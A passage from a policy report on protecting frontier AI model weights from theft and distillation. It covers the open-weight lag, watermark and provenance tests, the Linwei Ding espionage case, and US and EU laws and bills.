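| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
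| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's general figure comes from an index that combines many tests. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on it in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That suggests a lag of about five months, but Kimi's true score is likely between 148 and 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 from August 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. A lag calculated from one model is therefore very uncertain, and the average of several is more useful.

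Epoch also puts the average gap at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, they will need eight and a half months, rather than four, to match the hosted models of May 2026.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the more detailed test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and counted the steps they completed. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The simulation had no active defenders, so neither result shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

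The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than Opus 4.5. One long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was noticeably worse at the task, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their lag in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The two trends are compatible because they concern different skills, but a claim that open models are steadily catching up or steadily falling behind relies on only one of them.

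All these tests share a weakness. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that Epoch and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run models with simple standard tools, although developers train them to work in more elaborate coding programs. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest hosted American models.

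The lag is also measured only on models that people can download. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models that they keep private. If so, China's best models are closer to the frontier than its downloadable ones.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report followed seven months of document requests to and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

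The committees found that Chinese models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. They compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. A model is harder to find than a radio mast because a company may have bought software that contains a renamed version of it. The report therefore recommends a list of the AI components in software, like an ingredients list. It also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and supporting an American open-weight programme.

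The committees also connect open weights with distillation. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused Chinese laboratories of taking capabilities from American models and redistributing them worldwide as open weights.

The foreword rejects the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind, particularly in hacking, because Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after five months. Epoch's October figure for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, but it covers a wider range of hacking skills. The difference between the two figures is too small to make anyone safe.

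The committees also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a better example of harm than anything that followed the LLaMA leak, but they don't establish marginal risk, because a skilled attacker might have got in without the model.

Most of the recommendations Smalley lists would protect American buyers from dependence on China but would do little about attackers, who can download the same files regardless of what Congress decides about federal contracts.

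### What a lag of months does to the value of theft

A thief who steals a frontier model gains an advantage only until people can download an equally good one. If the theft starts on the day the model goes on sale:

useful lead = lag of open-weight models − time needed to steal the weights and get them running

The table applies this to the thefts calculated earlier for a model like GPT-4, ignoring the time needed for setup. A lag of four months is about 122 days, and a lag of seven months is about 213 days.

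| Theft | Days to copy | Lead with a 4-month lag | Lead with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images, compressed weights | 3.7 | 118 days | 209 days |
| Text and images, full size | 118 | 4 days | 95 days |
| Text only, compressed weights | 188 | None | 25 days |
| Text only, compressed, with answers verified | Nearly 8,000 | None | None |

Limits on outgoing data can therefore be useful without making theft impossible. If they stretch a theft to seven months, most thieves would do better to wait for a free download. The earlier estimate that a compressed, text-only theft succeeds 83% of the time is also less alarming, because the thief would end up with a model worth little more than one available for download.

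A stolen model's real lead over open-weight models could be longer for several reasons. The thief may start using it months before it goes on sale, while the developer is still testing it. An open-weight model with the same scores may be less useful, and a state may want the stolen weights to study them. If open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, as Beijing has reportedly considered requiring, a stolen frontier model would keep its value for years. Curbing distillation could have a similar but smaller effect if it slows the developers who publish their weights.

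Securing weights can therefore only do so much to prevent misuse. However well Anthropic guards a model, a terrorist could get a similar one in perhaps half a year if another company releases it without effective safeguards. A terrorist without a server may have to wait longer for a model that runs on a smaller machine. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming computer matched frontier performance within a year.

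The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. AISI calls them preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest hosted models can find and fix software flaws before attackers get similar tools. Half a year is long enough to patch a browser many times but too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so the delay does little against biological weapons unless developers also keep the dangerous ability out of the models they publish.

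## Tracing copies and acting against their holders

In January 2024 an anonymous user called Miqu Dev uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to Hugging Face without saying who had trained it. People who tried it noticed that it expected prompts in Mistral's format and answered much like Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted model. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further. He did not demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider attribution.

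The origin of Miqu was easy to settle because Mensch said it was Mistral's model and nobody contradicted him. He did not say what the watermark was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer, so the leak is poor evidence of how well watermarks work. When a holder denies that its model is a copy, the developer needs proof. The developer can examine the weights if the holder has published them, but has to work from the model's answers if the holder only sells those. In both cases it can look for a watermark, which is a mark deliberately added to the model, or a fingerprint, which is a trait the model already had.

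### A watermark that names the server

Brown and colleagues preferred a forensic watermark to their other defences. It is a 128-bit message, hidden in a layer's weights, that records when and where that copy of the layer existed, for example in which data centre.

Fine-tuning changes the weights and may garble part of the message, so the software first adds check bits. The code that Brown and colleagues chose, BCH(511,447), has 511 bits, 447 for data and 64 for checks. Codes of this type and length need about nine check bits for each error they can correct, so 64 are enough to correct seven errors.

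The software then spreads the code over many randomly chosen weights. In the usual version of this method, the developer keeps a secret sign, +1 or −1, for each of R weights. To write a 1, it moves every weight slightly in the direction of its sign, and to write a 0 it moves them all the other way. To read the bit, it multiplies each weight w by its sign s and adds up the results:

score = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_R w_R

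In an unmarked model the terms mostly cancel, and the score is typically about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. In a marked model the R small changes all add up in one direction. Brown and colleagues set each change to 6σ/√R, so together they add 6σ√R to the score, six times the typical score of an unmarked model. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of the standard deviation, which should hardly affect the model's answers.

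They also adjusted the pattern to be perpendicular to the direction in which training on a sample of ordinary text would move the weights, so fine-tuning should change it little. Computing a mark takes a tenth of a second on one GPU, so a developer could give every server its own mark.

In their test, they marked a single layer and fine-tuned it on 1.2 million tokens at several learning rates. Fewer than 3% of the code's bits were wrong afterward, and the decoder recovered all 128 bits of the message. The margin may have been thin, though. An error rate of 3% across the code's 511 bits would mean 15 errors, about twice what the code can correct. Either the real rate was well below 3%, or the unused data positions held known filler, leaving only 192 bits in doubt, with about six errors among them. The paper doesn't specify which.

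Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and they do not report testing it on a compressed copy. The repair training in their compression experiments used up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test. The paper is right that the watermark is "cheap", but without these tests its claim that the watermark is also "effective" is not fully supported.

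A thief who suspects a watermark can reorder the neurons in a layer, which moves the marked weights without affecting the output, though a developer with the original could probably match the neurons up again. If he has copies from two servers, he can subtract one from the other to see where their marks differ, or average them to weaken both marks.

### Testing two sets of weights for a common ancestor

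Most models carry no known watermark, so researchers have looked for fingerprints that reveal whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that training begins with random weights. Neuron 17 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles neuron 17 in the original. If the two models had started from separate random weights, neuron 17 in one would be no more similar to neuron 17 in the other than to any other neuron in that layer.

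The tester therefore measures how similar the two models are, shuffles the neurons of one of them many times, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + shuffled copies)

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, the p-value is 0.001. Independent models would give a result that extreme only once in a thousand tests, whatever data they were trained on. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

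These exact odds depend on assumptions about the architecture and training, which a holder can break by disguising the weights. The researchers therefore built a more robust test, which gives both models the same text and pairs up neurons that respond alike. It can also show which parts of a model came from elsewhere. It doesn't yield an exact p-value, but in the experiments its results behaved like p-values.

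The best-known accusation of copied weights did not include exact odds that the similarity was a coincidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Huawei's laboratory denied the claim, saying that it had trained the model on its own chips, had not built it on another company's model, and had credited the open-source code it used. The Pangu team added that the same method gives high scores to other pairs of models that nobody suspects of copying.

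That reply is a serious objection, because many networks have layers that vary in roughly the same way from first to last. A score of 0.927 therefore means little until somebody shows how often unrelated models score as high. The accusation may still be true, but the published figure cannot settle it. Even a proven match would have been evidence of uncredited reuse more than of theft, since Alibaba's licence let anyone modify and sell Qwen2.5-14B as long as they kept its notices.

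Businesses can use these tests too. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing a renamed Chinese model inside a product can take months. A buyer whose supplier hands over the weights could check which model they came from before signing the contract.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A developer can train its model to give a set reply to a secret nonsense phrase, then send that phrase to any service it suspects of running a copy. This test requires only query access to the service. If the service gives the same reply, coincidence is very unlikely. But fine-tuning may remove the trained response, and anyone who learns the phrase can block it.

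*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs no preparation. The tester sends the same random prompts to both models and counts how often they produce the same next token. Any two competent models will agree fairly often, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models known to be unrelated. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the developer's model 62% of the time, while the control figure is 54%. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives:

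z = (0.62 − 0.54) ÷ √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 tests. But the result is only as reliable as the choice of control models. If the suspect model writes Python code for French speakers, the controls should ideally do so too, or the tester may mistake a shared speciality for a common origin.

On more than 600 small models, between 5 and 10% of those the test flagged were not derived from the supposed parent, and it missed 10 to 20% of the ones that were. The test is accurate enough to start an investigation but not to accuse a company of a crime. Distillation can also mislead it, because a model trained on another model's outputs may agree with that model far more than any control does. A service that secretly forwards questions to another company's model, as Moonshot's did, would produce an even more misleading match.

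*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that avoids part of this problem. A model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and only the developer knows the order, which was random. If a suspect model also retains the later documents better, it was probably derived from the developer's weights. A model trained separately on the same documents should not show this pattern, because they would have been shuffled into a different order.

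| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result | How a holder might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark of Brown and colleagues | Suspect's weights and the secret key | Whole message recovered after light fine-tuning | Removal attacks untested |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Both sets of weights | Every related pair found among 210 | Disguising the weights defeats the exact version |
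| *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* | Answers from both models and from controls | 90–95% of flagged models really derived; 80–90% of derived models found | Heavy fine-tuning, or altering the answers |
| *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* | Training order, and the suspect's token probabilities or text | Odds of about 1 in 100 million or better for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models | Hiding probabilities and limiting output |

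The test based on training order requires either a great deal of the suspect's text or retraining several models for comparison. An outside judge would also need the training record, which developers are reluctant to show, partly because it might expose them to copyright claims. The researchers suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### What a match proves

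A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first, how the holder got the weights, or whether he knew where they came from. Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, should match Llama 2 as well as Mistral's original because Mistral trained it from Llama 2, which it did not steal. Investigators have to infer the rest from the circumstances. Shared weights are close to proof that a copy got out if the developer never released the model in any form, but they prove almost nothing about theft if thousands of people have downloaded it.

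A watermark that names a server and a date narrows the search to whoever could reach that server then, but it doesn't identify which of them took the copy. The developer must also have deposited the secret key with a trusted party beforehand, because anyone can take a finished model and choose the signs in a key so that it extracts any message they like.

All these tests need either the weights or the model's answers, and a spy agency that runs a stolen model on its own closed network reveals neither. Tracing therefore works best against people who publish or sell a model, and worst against spy agencies, which RAND considered the hardest thieves to keep out. Another country's spies might still find an agency's copy, and the developer could then use the copy's watermark to identify the server it was stolen from.

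### Theft and the case of Linwei Ding

American prosecutors would probably charge someone who stole weights under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The act protects trade secrets, which are valuable information that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, and the weights of a hosted model fit that description well. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. If the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, the crime becomes economic espionage and the maximum rises to 15 years.

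No public prosecution has tested the act on the weights of a frontier model. In the closest case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took the company's secrets about the machines that train models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen material described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding uploaded the files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at his desk.

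In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

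The judge's reason, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, was that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. In late 2023, after the uploads had ended, Ding applied to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. An employee who copies model weights before looking for a buyer could have the same defence.

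On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervision. He called the theft systematic and brazen, and went above the standard range of zero to six months. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is hard to show when Google still has all its files. That may explain the low range, and the same difficulty might lower the range for a thief caught before using stolen weights.

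The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's company Zhisuan and the start-up investor MiraclePlus, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The Act's legal test is easier to meet than the one prosecutors failed to meet. The government has to find that a company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, but it doesn't have to convince a jury. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions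 office, blocks the American property of the MiraclePlus funds, bars transactions with them except imports of goods, and forbids significant American investment in them.

MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Such sanctions could do serious harm to an investor that deals with American banks and companies, but they would have little effect on a state laboratory that needs neither.

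### The export control that never took effect

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips. It covered hosted models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in close allies. The rule left out open-weight models and hosted models weaker than the best open-weight one.

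Companies had until 15 May to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, chiefly because it considered the whole system too burdensome for American companies and insulting to friendly countries.

The rule would have done little to stop theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. It was aimed at developers that, for ordinary commercial reasons, keep their weights in foreign data centres, where guards, landlords and local laws may be less reliable. That risk is real, and withdrawing the rule left a gap. Congress has since concentrated on hardware. On 4 December 2026, three bills on chips and chip-making machines were close to being added to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Limits on chips may reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model, but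 they don't restrict where an American company may keep its weights.

### What the law requires of developers

Three sets of rules now deal with how developers protect their weights, on top of the companies' voluntary commitments.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
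| Security of weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Much the same | Set a security goal and meet it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

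SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum standard for that security. A company complies if it publishes a modest plan and follows it, but not if it promises SL4 and delivers SL3, so cautious companies have a reason to promise less.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a leading model, the developer would not have to tell the state until the theft led to death or injury, when the warning would be much less useful.

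The European code is better on this point. Companies that sign it must report a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. They must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside criminals. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a developer that refuses to sign must show some other way of meeting the Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. The code drops its security commitment for any model weaker than one that people can already download. This is sensible because guarding such a model protects the company's revenue more than the public.

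A bipartisan US House draft called the FRONTIER Act would set minimum nationwide safeguards and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

Congress currently has to ask the companies what has happened to their weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for details of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and of the security measures meant to prevent it. Alper reports for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Khanna warned the American lead could be erased in a click if China stole one advanced model.

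None of the five companies responded immediately to Reuters, and no reply seems to have become public since. A minority member of the House can't compel one, but that may soon change. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the majority on a committee can issue subpoenas. Confidential answers would be more useful than public ones, because a complete public answer would also teach future attackers.

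### The bills on extraction

Existing law fits distillation less well than theft. Just Security points out that nobody has settled whether answers collected from a model count as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised access might fit the use of fraudulent accounts better, but an American court has little power over a defendant who stays in China.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed penalizing foreign copiers without going through the courts. Under his bill of 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State would identify foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models and put them on a public list of attackers, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. Listed entities could then face blocking sanctions or be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List,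 which restricts what American companies may sell them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*), but there is no sign that either chamber has passed it. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Johnson (2026) reports a milder proposal from October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Under that proposal, the government's standards institute, NIST, would advise companies on defending themselves. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

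The government can add a company to the Entity List without a new law. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens American security. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had not listed anyone over distillation.

Zhipu's record suggests that listing would have a limited effect. The Commerce Department put the company on the list in January 2025 for helping China's military, and Zhipu has since run a distillation campaign against Claude and published some of the world's strongest open-weight models. A listing makes chips harder to buy, but it doesn't stop a company from opening accounts through resellers. Just Security also notes that other listed Chinese firms have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

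### After publication, and against a state

Once stolen weights are on the internet, the law can still punish whoever put them there and push copies out of mainstream services and businesses. Hugging Face can remove a page, a cloud company can refuse to host a model it knows to be stolen, and a bank's lawyers will not let the bank use one. This is worth doing because a model that people can find only through obscure torrents will reach fewer casual users. It will not keep the files from anyone determined to get them. Meta, for example, could not stop copies of LLaMA from spreading after the weights leaked.

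The developer's legal position also weakens as the copies spread. A court may decide that a file on thousands of hard drives is no longer a trade secret, at least in claims against people who had nothing to do with the theft. Copyright may not help either, because it is unsettled whether it covers numbers computed in training. So the developer should act in the first hours, when there may be only one uploader and one website to deal with.

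When a state is behind a theft, prosecutors can usually try the suspects only if they travel to a country that will arrest and extradite them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Hackers can work from an office in their own country, so they rarely risk arrest abroad. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine secrets, was caught because he went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years.

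Sanctions can hurt companies that profit from a state's theft if those companies sell abroad or need foreign money and somebody can connect their product to the stolen model. A good watermark would be most useful to a government for making that connection. If an agency keeps the weights for its own hackers, there is no product to test or company to punish. The injured government can then complain in private, retaliate in kind or offer to stop similar operations of its own, but only if the developer noticed the theft and reported it.
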